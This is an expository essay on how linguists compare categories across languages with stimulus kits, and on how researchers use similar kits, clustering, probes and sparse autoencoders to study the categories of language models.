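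The apple in the ring was far from the container cluster. Levinson and Meira infer that languages tend to separate being enclosed on a flat surface from being inside a container. Speakers who mistook the ring for a plate could have produced the same result. But a house inside a fence was also far from the cluster, and a fence is hard to mistake for a plate, so Levinson and Meira's explanation seems more likely.

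A later study, *"Natural concepts" revisited in the spatial-topological domain*, asked speakers of seven languages, including Korean and English, for the best examples of their spatial terms. It found substantial agreement within and across the languages. As with colour, speakers of different languages may agree more about the centre of a category than about its edges. However, all seven were large, written languages, so the agreement may not extend to languages like Tiriyó.

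Majid and colleagues treated naming film clips of cutting and breaking as a kind of sorting, with each verb as a pile of clips. For each language, they scored a pair of clips 1 if at least one speaker used the same verb for both, and 0 otherwise. The 61 clips make 1,830 pairs. This rule let them include languages for which they had only one speaker, although a language with seven speakers had more chances to score a 1.

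Correspondence analysis first separated opening, peeling and taking apart from the rest. Among the remaining clips, it found three main dimensions, which the researchers then had to interpret:

1. The first runs from slicing a carrot to smashing a plate with a hammer. Majid and colleagues think it reflects how predictable the place of separation is. A carrot comes apart where the knife is, while a plate may crack anywhere.
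2. The second separates tearing cloth by hand from everything else.
3. The third separates snapping a stick from smashing a pot.

They also considered calling the first dimension the agent's degree of control, since the two usually go together, but decided against it because *cut* also applies to accidents. One clip showed someone cutting a finger while slicing an orange. An analysis can therefore find a dimension without labelling it, but people need a case that separates the possible labels to choose one.

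Languages differ in where their boundaries fall along the first dimension. Chopping a branch with an axe lies in the middle. English speakers often used *cut* for it, as they did for slicing, while German speakers used *schlagen*, which also covers other sharp blows. Sranan, a Caribbean creole, has verbs from English *cut* and *break*, but *koti*, the one from *cut*, covers any clean separation, with or without a blade. Sranan speakers therefore use *koti* for snapping a thread by hand, which English speakers call breaking.

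The number of verbs ranged from three in Yélî Dnye to more than 50 in Tzeltal, a Mayan language. Yet the dimensions for individual languages resembled the pooled ones fairly closely, with average correlations of 0.83, 0.79 and 0.62. *The cross-linguistic categorization of everyday events* (Majid, Boster and Bowerman, 2008) similarly concludes that languages largely share the dimensions of this domain but differ in the number and boundaries of their categories.

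### Does the grid create what it finds?

John Lucy's charge that words may form a set only because the analyst grouped them applies to the colour kit in particular. Lucy argues that Berlin and Kay's work "sets up a procedure which guarantees both their discovery and their form", where "their" refers to universals. A word in some language might apply to some reddish chips, but the investigator decides to count it as "red".

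Kay and Regier used a statistical test, rather than visual judgement, to check whether colour words from different languages cluster. They represented each word as a point in a space where distances roughly match how different colours look. For every word, they measured the distance to the closest word in each of the other languages, then added up all the distances. Next, they picked a random angle for each language and rotated all its words around the hue circle by that angle. This preserved the spacing of words within each language but removed any alignment between languages. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the real total was lower than every rotated total, so the clustering was not an illusion of the investigators.

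Colour words could still line up across languages because of the chips. Witzel (2016), in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms*, points out that the standard chips vary in saturation, or vividness, and that this variation is a peculiarity of the set, not a property of human vision. In a set of 23 chips that other researchers had used with speakers of Hadza, a language of Tanzania, the most vivid chips coincided with typical English reds, yellows, oranges and blues. The more a chip's saturation stood out, the more Hadza speakers agreed on its name (a correlation of 0.68). If vivid chips attract names everywhere, colour words will line up across languages, and the rotation test will detect the alignment but not its cause. Witzel's correlation doesn't prove that saturation produced the pattern, but a kit with more even saturation could help show whether it did.

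The Hadza data support Lucy in another way. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the average speaker named only about half of the 23 chips, and that "don't know" was the most common answer. A fieldworker who insisted on a name for every chip would have recorded a complete set of colour names for speakers who name only some colours. However, 74% of the groups of chips that a speaker gave the same name fell entirely within one of the proposed universal categories, though small groups are more likely to do so. A later colour kit from the Max Planck Institute, *The language of vision I* (2007), tests whether a language has dedicated colour words and how consistently people use them.

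Lucy would start from grammar instead. Lucy and Gaskins (2003) argue that a comparison of languages cannot begin by assuming access to reality independent of any language. For colour, this means looking at how the words behave in sentences. English speakers can *blacken* or *whiten* something but not *yellowen* it, so English colour words may not be a uniform set. Majid accepts that grammar can reveal parts of a word's meaning but notes, following Kay, that some grammatical restrictions are arbitrary. This one may have more to do with sound, since *black*, *white* and *red*, which take *-en*, end in a *k*, *t* or *d* sound, while *yellow*, *green* and *blue* do not.

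Levinson and Meira partly meet Lucy's demand, because they used grammar to decide what counted as a spatial description. They compared only terms that appear in a language's ordinary answer to a "where" question. Speakers of Yukatek, a Mayan language, described about a third of the pictures in some other way, so those pictures fell outside simple location in Yukatek. Levinson and Meira admit that a researcher may build familiar distinctions into the grid and then find them in the results. Their remedy is to have fieldworkers who know very different languages build and pilot the kit together. The attachment cluster suggests that this helped, although the cluster could not have appeared if the kit had left out stamps and earrings.

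The cut and break clips test a domain's limits more directly. The researchers deliberately included events from outside the domain, such as opening a book. Speakers of a few languages sometimes used the same verbs for these as for breaking a stick, but across the sample the two kinds of event rarely shared a verb.

### What a picture cannot show

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka raises a related doubt about domains. Many languages have no word for "colour", and she asks how anyone could prove that speakers have a concept they have no word for. Majid answers that researchers can look at what people do, either by asking them to sort pictures or clips into piles without naming them, or by using word association, as with the Arrernte colour words. Both methods can provide evidence for a domain that has no name. However, sorting shows how people group things, which may differ from how their language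 groups them.

Wierzbicka's other objection is that "the most important things are invisible". A clip can show a hand and a hammer, but not a value, a motive or an obligation. Majid replies with a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed American students a short film of triangles and a circle moving. Most of the students described a love triangle and called the shapes villainous or heroic. Majid adds that simple animations have also drawn rich descriptions from people unfamiliar with video.

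Pictures can get people to talk about motives, but it is harder to build a grid of motives, because a grid needs stimuli that differ in known ways. A researcher can measure how far a triangle moved, but whether it seems villainous depends on the viewer. To find the limits of a verb like *betray*, the researcher might need two films that differ only in whether somebody has made a promise, and would then have to check that viewers noticed the promise and understood it as one.

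## How do models group things when given stimulus kits?

Researchers have given language models several kits like those fieldworkers use, and in one case the same colour chips. A model can judge millions of items, where a person might tire after 60. But its training text includes a great deal about how people sort colours, animals and furniture, so its answers are harder to interpret than those of a speaker who has never heard of the kit.

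### Colour chips written as numbers

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave the 330 chips of the World Color Survey to 39 models. Most of the models take only text, so they represented each chip by its red, green and blue values. They asked for the chip's colour and allowed 14 answers, including "Red", "Peach" and "Maroon". Each model got the chips one at a time, in random order and without its earlier answers.

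Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model drew boundaries close to those of English speakers. Many others, especially small models and those not trained to follow instructions, produced no coherent groups, despite all the English in their training data. All the models had to answer in English words, but the groups from Olmo 2 32B and Qwen 2.5 VL 7B were less like those of English speakers than like those of speakers of languages such as Mayoruna, an Amazonian language in the survey. So a kit can reveal unexpected boundaries even when the researchers supply the labels.

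Imel and Zaslavsky's list of 14 labels still limited which categories could appear. It omits "turquoise", which GPT-4 chose as the main name for 46 chips in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), while people chose it for only 15. Given this list, a model with such a broad turquoise category would have had to split it, probably between "Blue" and "Green", and its categories would have looked more like those of English than they were. GPT-4 also drew different boundaries when prompted in Russian, for instance separating lighter from darker blues. The prompt language therefore works like a contact language, and a kit in English recovers only one of GPT-4's colour maps.

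The notation also matters. When Imel and Zaslavsky described the same chips to the four best models in CIELAB coordinates, in which equal distances look roughly equally different to people, all four did much worse. Web pages often put colour names next to red-green-blue values, so the models may have learned to associate the names with the notation more than with the colours themselves.

### Passing nonsense words down a chain

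To find out whether the models were merely repeating English, Imel and Zaslavsky replaced the colour words with nonsense such as "tovo" and "feglu". They adapted an experiment that psychologists had run with people:

1. Pair random chips with nonsense words at random, using six examples for each word. Most chains start with two to six words, and some with 14.
2. Show the model the examples as "features" with a "label", without mentioning colour.
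3. Ask it to label all 330 chips.
4. Draw a new random sample from its answers, use this as the examples for the next round, and continue for up to 13 rounds.

Each round passes on only a small part of the vocabulary and the model fills in the rest, so its own preferences build up along the chain. In theory, if all the learners follow the rules of probability and start with the same expectations, the vocabularies will eventually reflect those expectations and not the random starting vocabulary. The researcher chooses the stimuli and the number of words but not the categories, which makes this one of the less leading ways to question a model.

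All four of the large models tested turned random pairings into orderly regions. Gemini 2.0 ended up with vocabularies as simple or as complex as those of real languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen drifted towards simple ones. With four smaller models, 19 of the 20 chains ended with one word for everything.

To test whether the orderly regions were also human-like, Imel and Zaslavsky rotated the final maps around the hue circle, as Kay and Regier had done with human languages. Rotation made Gemini's maps fit the survey's languages less well, but the results for the other models were less conclusive. Imel and Zaslavsky also ran the 14-word chains with a simple program that gives each chip the label of the nearest example. Gemini's maps resembled human languages more than the program's did, but the other models' maps resembled human languages less than the program's did.

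Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that Gemini has a human-like bias of its own and isn't just imitating its training data. But Gemini may have recognised the "features" as colours, because colours are often written as three numbers between 0 and 1. If so, its knowledge of colour words would produce the same result and also explain why it beat a program with no information about colour. Disguising the numbers would help settle this, but the chains used only red-green-blue values because the models did so badly with CIELAB.

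A less familiar domain avoids part of this problem. Imel and Zaslavsky made 64 circles by combining eight sizes with eight angles of an inner spoke. Gemini struggled when the circles were presented as pairs of numbers, but with pictures, its four-word chains developed compact groups that depended on both size and angle. But compactness alone is weak evidence that a category is human-like. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) cites work in which neural networks learned colour systems more easily when the categories were more *convex*, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. It also describes simple artificial agents that developed colour categories from scratch by playing naming games.

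### The odd one out among 1,854 objects

Unlike colours, objects have no ready-made coordinates, so psychologists often use comparisons to infer how people group them. A person sees three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (the example in *VICE* (2022)), and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects which similarities matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that tomato and milk might go together as food when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine. Putting an object in many triplets therefore reveals many of its properties without anyone having to list them beforehand.

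Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both several generations old now. The analysis goes like this:

1. Choose triplets. The 1,854 objects come from a database called THINGS and form about 1.06 billion triplets. Du and colleagues used 4.7 million, mirroring those that people had already judged.
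2. Collect the choices. ChatGPT-3.5 read the name and a short description of each object, and Gemini saw photographs.
3. Give every object an *embedding*, *x*, which starts as a list of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. Use the embeddings to predict the choices. The probability that objects *i* and *j* are the most similar pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is:

   *p = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]*

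4. Adjust the numbers to make the model's actual choices more probable. No number may fall below zero, and a penalty on their total pushes most of them to zero or close to it.
5. Discard dimensions that hardly any object uses, along with near-duplicates, and keep the 66 largest.
6. Look at the objects that score highest on each dimension, and name it.

Suppose the suit scores 1.0, the car 1.2 and the flamingo 0 on one dimension, while the suit and the car score 0 and the flamingo 1.5 on another. The product *xᵢ·xⱼ* is then 1.2 for the suit and the car and 0 for the other two pairs, so the flamingo is the odd one out with probability *e*^1.2 / (*e*^1.2 + 1 + 1), or about 0.62. Nobody has to decide that the first dimension means "made by people" to calculate this.

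| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted correctly (guessing: 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated ceiling, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions easy to name, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions strongly correlated with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |

Both models had dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport, as people did. But ChatGPT-3.5 separated frozen treats from hot drinks and livestock from wild animals, where people had broader groups. Gemini had a dimension for insects that combined the human dimensions for animals and for disgusting things. Neither model had the human dimensions for red and black. This is unsurprising for ChatGPT-3.5, which received no pictures, but Gemini did receive them.

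Later studies have used other models and stimuli. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 similarity judgements from each of 77 models. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* gave GPT-4o triplets drawn from 32 materials. GPT-4o agreed with people on 47% of the triplets, compared with 33% expected by chance, and its choices were more consistent with one another than people's were. A model can evidently group things in a stable way that differs a good deal from ours.

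### Where the human labels return

Human categories return at step 6, when people first name the dimensions. Ten of the researchers looked at pictures of the top objects for each dimension and suggested labels of one or two words, and the lead authors chose the final ones. The researchers used pictures even for ChatGPT-3.5, which had read only text, so they could see colours and shapes that the model had not.

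Du and colleagues acknowledge that each dimension combines several attributes but gets only one label. The dimension labeled "frozen treats", for instance, might really be "things that melt". To test this, a researcher could write new triplets that include a candle or a snowman and predict the model's choices, as one would test a guess about group 17. The six dimensions of ChatGPT-3.5 and nine of Gemini that were hard to name deserve particular attention, because a category without an English name would probably be among them. Some may be noise, but four of the human dimensions were hard to name too, so that difficulty alone doesn't show which ones are noise.

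Du and colleagues also based the number of dimensions partly on an earlier human study, keeping 66 to match it, though they checked that further dimensions added little. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) instead chooses the number by testing how well different numbers predict data held back from training.

Researchers can also compute the choices from activations instead of asking the model. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) did this for 20 million triplets with a vision network. The two methods may give different groups. Du and colleagues compared them on 48 objects, and the resulting similarities correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's stated choices also matched people much better than its activations did (0.70 against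 0.42). Its answers may draw on later processing that the chosen activations miss, or the similarity measure may be poor. In either case, "the model's grouping" is ambiguous unless the researcher says how they obtained it.

### Are human categories inefficient?

Grouping things loses detail. The word "bird" saves a speaker from naming a species, but leaves the listener unsure whether to picture a robin or a penguin. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore treat a colour vocabulary as a form of compression and give it a score, where lower is better:

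*F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)*

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, roughly how many bits of information the word *W* carries about the speaker's meaning *M*. The second is its accuracy, or how much a listener learns from the word about the actual colour *U*, and β sets the weight given to accuracy. A language with one word for all colours would score zero on both. Real languages come close to the best possible trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

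Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about people. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. For more than 40 models, they obtained an embedding for each item from the model's input or its inner layers. They then sorted the embeddings with *k-means*, a procedure for finding a given number of groups whose members lie close to the group's average.

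The groups matched the human categories moderately well. The best layers averaged about 0.55 on a scale where chance agreement scores 0 and identical groups score 1. The models did worse on *typicality*, which is how good an example of its category an item is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, and for most models this closeness had a correlation below 0.2 with people's ratings. Colour categories show roughly the reverse pattern across human languages, with centres that match better than their boundaries. The embedding test is crude, though, because "bird" appears in different kinds of sentences from "robin", so its embedding need not lie at the centre of the embeddings for individual birds.

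Shani and colleagues then scored the groups as compression, again with lower scores being better:

*L = complexity + β × distortion*

Complexity is the number of bits needed to specify an item's group, and distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. The models' groups always scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models tend to form statistically compact groups, while people keep richer, less efficient categories.

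The method almost guarantees this result. It measures distortion in the model's own embeddings, and k-means searches for the groups with the least distortion there, so the human categories could at best tie on this term. The complexity term probably helps the models too. Complexity is highest when groups are equal in size, reaching log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, for ten groups. Category lists written for an experiment tend to be of similar length, while k-means can make uneven groups. The scores therefore show little more than that the two groupings differ.

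This also explains the apparent conflict between the two studies. Imel and Zaslavsky measured accuracy in a colour space based on human perception, where human categories score as efficient. In a space built from people's similarity judgements, models, rather than people, would probably look inefficient.

Shani and colleagues also set the number of groups to the number of human categories when they measured agreement. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which repeats their test with features from sparse autoencoders, does the same. A model that most naturally divided these items into 20 or 60 groups would still have to produce 34.

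### Neurons that respond to "cat"

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compare human judgements with groupings based on individual neurons, using a method later called ExpertLens. For a concept such as "cat", they had a language model write 400 sentences that mention cats, and took 1,000 sentences about other concepts for comparison. They tested how well each neuron's activation separated the two sets, and called the neurons that scored above a threshold "expert neurons". Two concepts are similar if they share many experts. If "cat" and "dog" each had 100 experts and shared 60, there would be 140 different experts in total, and the similarity would be 60/140, or 0.43.

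Fedzechkina and colleagues compared these scores with people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs. The correlations were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 for three sizes of the Pythia model, close to the 0.84 correlation between different people's ratings. The experts also showed some hierarchy. Of those shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal", compared with less than 10% in two control conditions.

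People chose every concept here, so the method can't discover a new one. It measures how much the model's neurons for those concepts overlap. Some of that overlap may come from the sentences, since a story about a cat may well mention a dog. One could check this by measuring how many words the sentences for two concepts share, then testing whether neuron overlap still predicts people's ratings after controlling for shared words.

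When Fedzechkina and colleagues used embeddings of single words from the same models, the highest correlation was only 0.25. The expert neurons may well be the better measure, because they distinguish between senses of a word, such as *apple* the fruit and Apple the company. But a researcher who chooses a measure because it agrees best with people cannot then use that agreement as evidence that the model groups things as people do.

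### How the studies compare with fieldwork

| Study | What the model does | Order and wording | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imel and Zaslavsky | picks a label from a list | random order; numbers and pictures | English words, nonsense words |
| Du and colleagues | picks one of three, then explains | one standard prompt per model | odd one out |
| Shani and colleagues | processes words without answering | several prompt templates | grouping, typicality |
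| Fedzechkina and colleagues | processes sentences without answering | repeated with different sentences | similarity of pairs, hierarchy |

Majid recommends collecting free descriptions before asking for a judgement, but none of the four did. A forced choice always produces an answer, even if the model has no settled grouping, whereas Hadza speakers shown a colour chip could say "don't know". Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, come closer to free response. Without asking for a judgement, they gave small models a list of four members of a category, such as sports, and measured which words became more likely to come next. Other members of the category gained more probability than words outside it.

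Practice items need more care with models than with people, because a worked example can teach a model the grouping that the researcher hopes to find. Imel and Zaslavsky used a helpful alternative in the chains with nonsense words, where they first checked that the models could reproduce the labels of the examples. The models were right about 80% of the time or more, except in the 14-word chains.

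Researchers usually pay too little attention to the order of items. Lepori and colleagues found that showing the same four words in a different order moved a model's activations in a different direction. The average similarity between the two directions was at most about 0.6, where 1 means they are identical. Du and colleagues repeated 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each, but always with the same prompt, so their ceilings account for random variation but not for effects of order.

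Using several tasks can show whether a model's grouping is stable or depends on how the question is asked. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) had people and older models list the features of things, pick odd ones out and rate pairs for similarity. People's answers gave much the same structure in each task, while the models' structure depended more on the task. Similarities from one model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variance in people's pair ratings, but those from its odd-one-out choices accounted for 69%. Newer models may be more consistent, but testing this takes more than one task.

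### A speaker who has read the survey

A model may have already read how people respond to a stimulus kit, unlike the Tiriyó speakers who described Levinson and Meira's pictures. Its training data may include the World Color Survey, textbook chapters about the survey, and published *norms*, which are tables of people's average ratings of words. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall the questions, score the answers, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score.

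Answers to the object kit are also available as text. *Centaur* (2024), which trained a language model to imitate people in psychology experiments, wrote out 2.6 million human odd-one-out choices as prompts. A model trained on such prompts could answer some of the triplets from memory. Shani and colleagues digitised the 1970s ratings because no machine-readable version existed, so the models they tested were less likely to have memorised them. They then released the data, so later models may have trained on it.

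Training on text about people doesn't automatically make a model rate things as people do, though. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models' memorability ratings for words and sentences didn't correlate with people's until the researchers trained the models on a few hundred examples. So researchers should check each kit for contamination.

Learning a category from text is different from memorising the answer to a test. Korean children learn *kkita* from other speakers, and nobody regards this as contamination. Similarly, if a model has learned from millions of sentences to treat penguins as unusual birds, and does so whenever birds come up, the category is its own. A model that has memorised an answer may give it only when the task resembles the published test. One check is whether the same grouping appears in a different kind of task, such as continuing a story.

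New photographs, unfamiliar objects and made-up domains like the circles with spokes give a model less to recall. Researchers could also alter a published kit so that the familiar answer is wrong, for example by stating in the prompt that the numbers for red and blue are swapped. A model that still gave the published colour names would either be relying on memory or have missed the instruction. A few easy questions could check whether it had missed the instruction.

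### Who chose the objects?

A kit can favour agreement with human categories even if the model has never seen it. THINGS consists of common objects that have English names and can be photographed. Shani and colleagues took their items from lists of birds, furniture and so on that psychologists had compiled to study those categories. Birds and furniture differ so much that almost any reasonable measure of similarity will separate them. Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word a single fixed embedding, matched the human categories about as well as modern language models did.

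If a model picks the same odd one out as people do in new triplets, it can draw the distinctions people draw, and it uses them at least for that task. This is a good reason to expect it to understand ordinary talk about ordinary objects. But it is weak evidence that the model's categories are human ones in general, because a kit may leave out the items that would reveal a difference. For example, English and Korean would seem to group spatial relations the same way if a kit left out the cassette and the ring.

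Language models also process text other than object names, such as code, tables and unfinished sentences, and some of their categories may apply only to such text. One way to look for these categories is to start with the dimensions a model shares least with other models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) ranks the dimensions of 162 vision models by how widely they recur in other models, regardless of whether people can name them. The lowest dimensions in such a ranking would be worth examining, although this study too used the 1,854 objects from THINGS.

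## Can a model's categories be found in its activations without labels?

A stimulus set shows only how a model groups the items people chose for it. To get around this, researchers can run a model on ordinary text, save its activations and look for groups in them. They still have to define what counts as a group, and that definition affects what they find.

### Coarse labels in, finer groups out

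An early attempt kept the probe but removed most of its labels. An ordinary probe for named entities learns from phrases labelled "person", "date", "organisation" and so on. Michael and colleagues told theirs only whether a phrase was a named entity at all, but made it reach its answer through *N* unnamed subclasses. They called this *latent subclass learning*:

*p = σ( ln( e^(w₁·h) + e^(w₂·h) + … + e^(w_N·h) ) )*

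Each subclass has its own weights. Suppose there are three subclasses, and their weights give a phrase totals of 3, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these totals are about 20.1, 1 and 0.4, and their sum, *S*, is about 21.5. Since σ(ln *S*) equals *S*/(1 + *S*), the probability that the phrase is a named entity is 21.5/22.5, or 0.96. The first subclass supplies 94% of the sum, so the phrase is assigned to it.

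The formula would work just as well if the probe put everything in one subclass, so Michael and colleagues added two terms to the training error. Both are based on *entropy*, which is 0 when one subclass has all the probability and ln *N* when all *N* subclasses share it equally. The first term is ln *N* minus the entropy of the average assignment, and it is small when the phrases are spread across many subclasses. The second is the average entropy of the individual assignments, and it is small when each phrase clearly belongs to one subclass.

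They tested the terms separately and together on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using 32 subclasses. The F1 score below measures how closely the groups match the human entity types. It is high when phrases in the same group share a type and phrases of the same type share a group.

| Training | Subclasses in effective use | Subclasses per phrase | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither term | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
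| first term only | 4.8 | 31.2 | 0.27 |
| second term only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| both terms | 7.0 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| ordinary probe, full labels | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

With only the first term, the probe spread nearly every phrase across almost all 32 subclasses, which satisfies that term without grouping the phrases. With only the second, it put every phrase in the same subclass.

The 0.87 shows that a probe can recover the human types from BERT's activations when it is given labels for them. The 0.48 suggests that other divisions stand out more without those labels. For example, BERT grouped people with countries and nationalities, while ELMo had a clear group for people. The human scheme separates cardinal numbers like *three* from ordinals like *third*, but both models grouped ordinals with small numbers, up to about seven, and kept larger numbers apart. Michael and colleagues suggest one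 mundane explanation for BERT's missing group of people: BERT breaks rare words, including many names, into pieces.

The researchers describe the test as specific but weak. If it finds a familiar category without using its label, this is good evidence that the category is prominent in the activations, but a category it doesn't find may still be there. The first entropy term is smallest when all the subclasses are equally common, which biases the method against models that have one huge group and several tiny ones. They also chose the domain, "named entities", in advance, which John Lucy would probably have objected to.

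The method is now mainly of historical interest, and later researchers dropped the remaining label.

### Grouping activations directly

The simplest way to do without labels is *clustering*, which groups activations that lie close together. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, did it like this:

1. Run 250,000 sentences of news through BERT and save each word's activation. Drop words that occur only once or more than ten times, along with grammatical words such as prepositions. This leaves about 210,000 activations.
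2. Put each activation in a group of its own. Then repeatedly merge the two groups whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between activations and the average of their group.
3. Stop when 1,000 groups remain.
4. Show people the words in a group, with their sentences, and ask whether the group is meaningful and what to call it.

Three annotators examined 279 groups from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Many groups did not follow the categories that linguists usually probe for. Only 30% of the 1,000 groups matched a part of speech, even though Dalvi and colleagues counted a group as a match if 90% of its words had the same tag. For example, the part-of-speech scheme has a single tag for numbers, but one group contained decimals used as percentages and a neighbouring group contained decimals used for money.

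Another group combined *moms*, *granny* and *aunt* with *maid*, *nanny* and *housekeeper*. Dalvi and colleagues label this group "feminine roles" and take it as evidence that BERT associates these jobs with women. They may well be right, but "people who look after a household" fits the same words. Running a few sentences about butlers and female pilots through BERT would help decide between the two descriptions.

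Clustering 200,000 activations this way takes about 400 gigabytes of memory, so Dalvi and colleagues had to leave something out in step 1. Because they left out prepositions, their groups could not show whether BERT treats *in* and *on* as English speakers do. In step 4, a group counted as "meaningful" if a person could identify a linguistic relation between its words. Dalvi and colleagues allow that BERT may have learned relations that people can't recognise. If so, groups based on those relations would be among the 36 that the annotators rejected, mixed in with failures of the clustering.

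In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used k-means to sort the activations of code models into 350 groups. One group contained mathematical operations such as *abs*, *max* and *floor*. Another contained both JavaScript's *function* and Python's *def*, which do the same job but look nothing alike. They also tested whether the groups stayed the same after changes to the code that should not matter. On a scale where 0 means the groups kept the same members, renaming variables scored about 0.33 and shuffling the order of statements scored up to 0.47. They consider the groups robust, which seems generous for a score of 0.47.

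K-means puts every activation in some group, whether or not it belongs with anything. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) used a method that can leave activations ungrouped. It first compressed the activations to 50 dimensions in a way that tries to keep neighbours together, then grouped only those in dense regions, which could be any shape. Across nine models, the median share of tokens grouped was 45%, falling from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. But a group needed at least 50 of the 100,000 sampled tokens, so the method treated any rarer category as noise.

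Specht and colleagues also clustered English and Mandarin text together. Tokens from a sentence and its translation fell into the same group most often in Qwen, less often in Llama and never in GPT-2. Spelling can't explain a group that contains English and Mandarin words for the same thing.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A word can belong to several categories at once. *Moms* is plural, refers to women and is informal. Clustering normally has to choose one of these, while a sparse autoencoder can describe one activation with several features. It turns an activation *h* into a long list of numbers, *f*, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

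*f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)*  and  *ĥ = W_d f + b_d*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of *f* has its own direction of length 1, a column of *W_d*, and the rebuilt activation is a sum of these directions, weighted by the entries, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to reduce:

*L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)*

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, with strength λ, that pushes most entries to 0. A newer design called TopK replaces the penalty by keeping only the *k* largest entries. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that the method split up a one-layer model with 512 neurons into features that were easier to interpret than the neurons. Many people hoped that it would eventually list every feature in a large model.

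Even without labels, the formula works as an etic grid because it determines what kinds of category can appear, much as the choice of colour chips does.

The formula assumes that a feature is a direction that an activation can have more or less of. But some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which an autoencoder has to cut into separate pieces.

The penalty also favours some descriptions of an activation over others. Suppose a model represents penguins as the sum of three perpendicular directions of length 1, for birds, swimming and cold places. An autoencoder can rebuild this activation with three entries of 1, which gives a penalty of 3λ, or with one "penguin" entry of √3, which gives a penalty of 1.73λ. Both reconstructions are equally good, so if the dictionary has room, training will lead to the "penguin" entry, even if the model's later layers only use the three directions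 separately.

The researcher also chooses *M*, the size of the dictionary. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem. If a dictionary has one feature for words starting with L and another for the word *lion*, the general feature may not respond to *lion*, because the specific one already covers it. A researcher who took the general feature for one of the model's categories would find an exception that the autoencoder, not the model, had created.

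Hindupur and colleagues showed in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each autoencoder design builds in assumptions about the shape of concepts and tends to miss concepts that violate them. Changing the design can therefore reveal some categories and hide others.

### The same model, a different seed

An autoencoder's random starting weights depend on a number called the *seed*. If the features it finds were simply the model's own categories, changing the seed should have little effect on the features.

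To test this, Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same text in the same order. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the overall similarity was as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as shared if the two features were matched with a similarity of at least 0.7 both when comparing the weights that detect a feature and when comparing the weights that rebuild the activation.

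Separately trained autoencoders shared only 42% of their features in one comparison, and 30% in another, which used Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies had found over 90% overlap between small autoencoders trained on GPT-2.

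Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A researcher with only the second dictionary would have been in the same position as the linguist who never came across *kkita*, with no reason to suspect that the first feature existed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

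*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) suggests that this instability is less worrying than it looks. The features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms. Groups of them also cover the same regions of activation space across runs, even though the individual directions differ.

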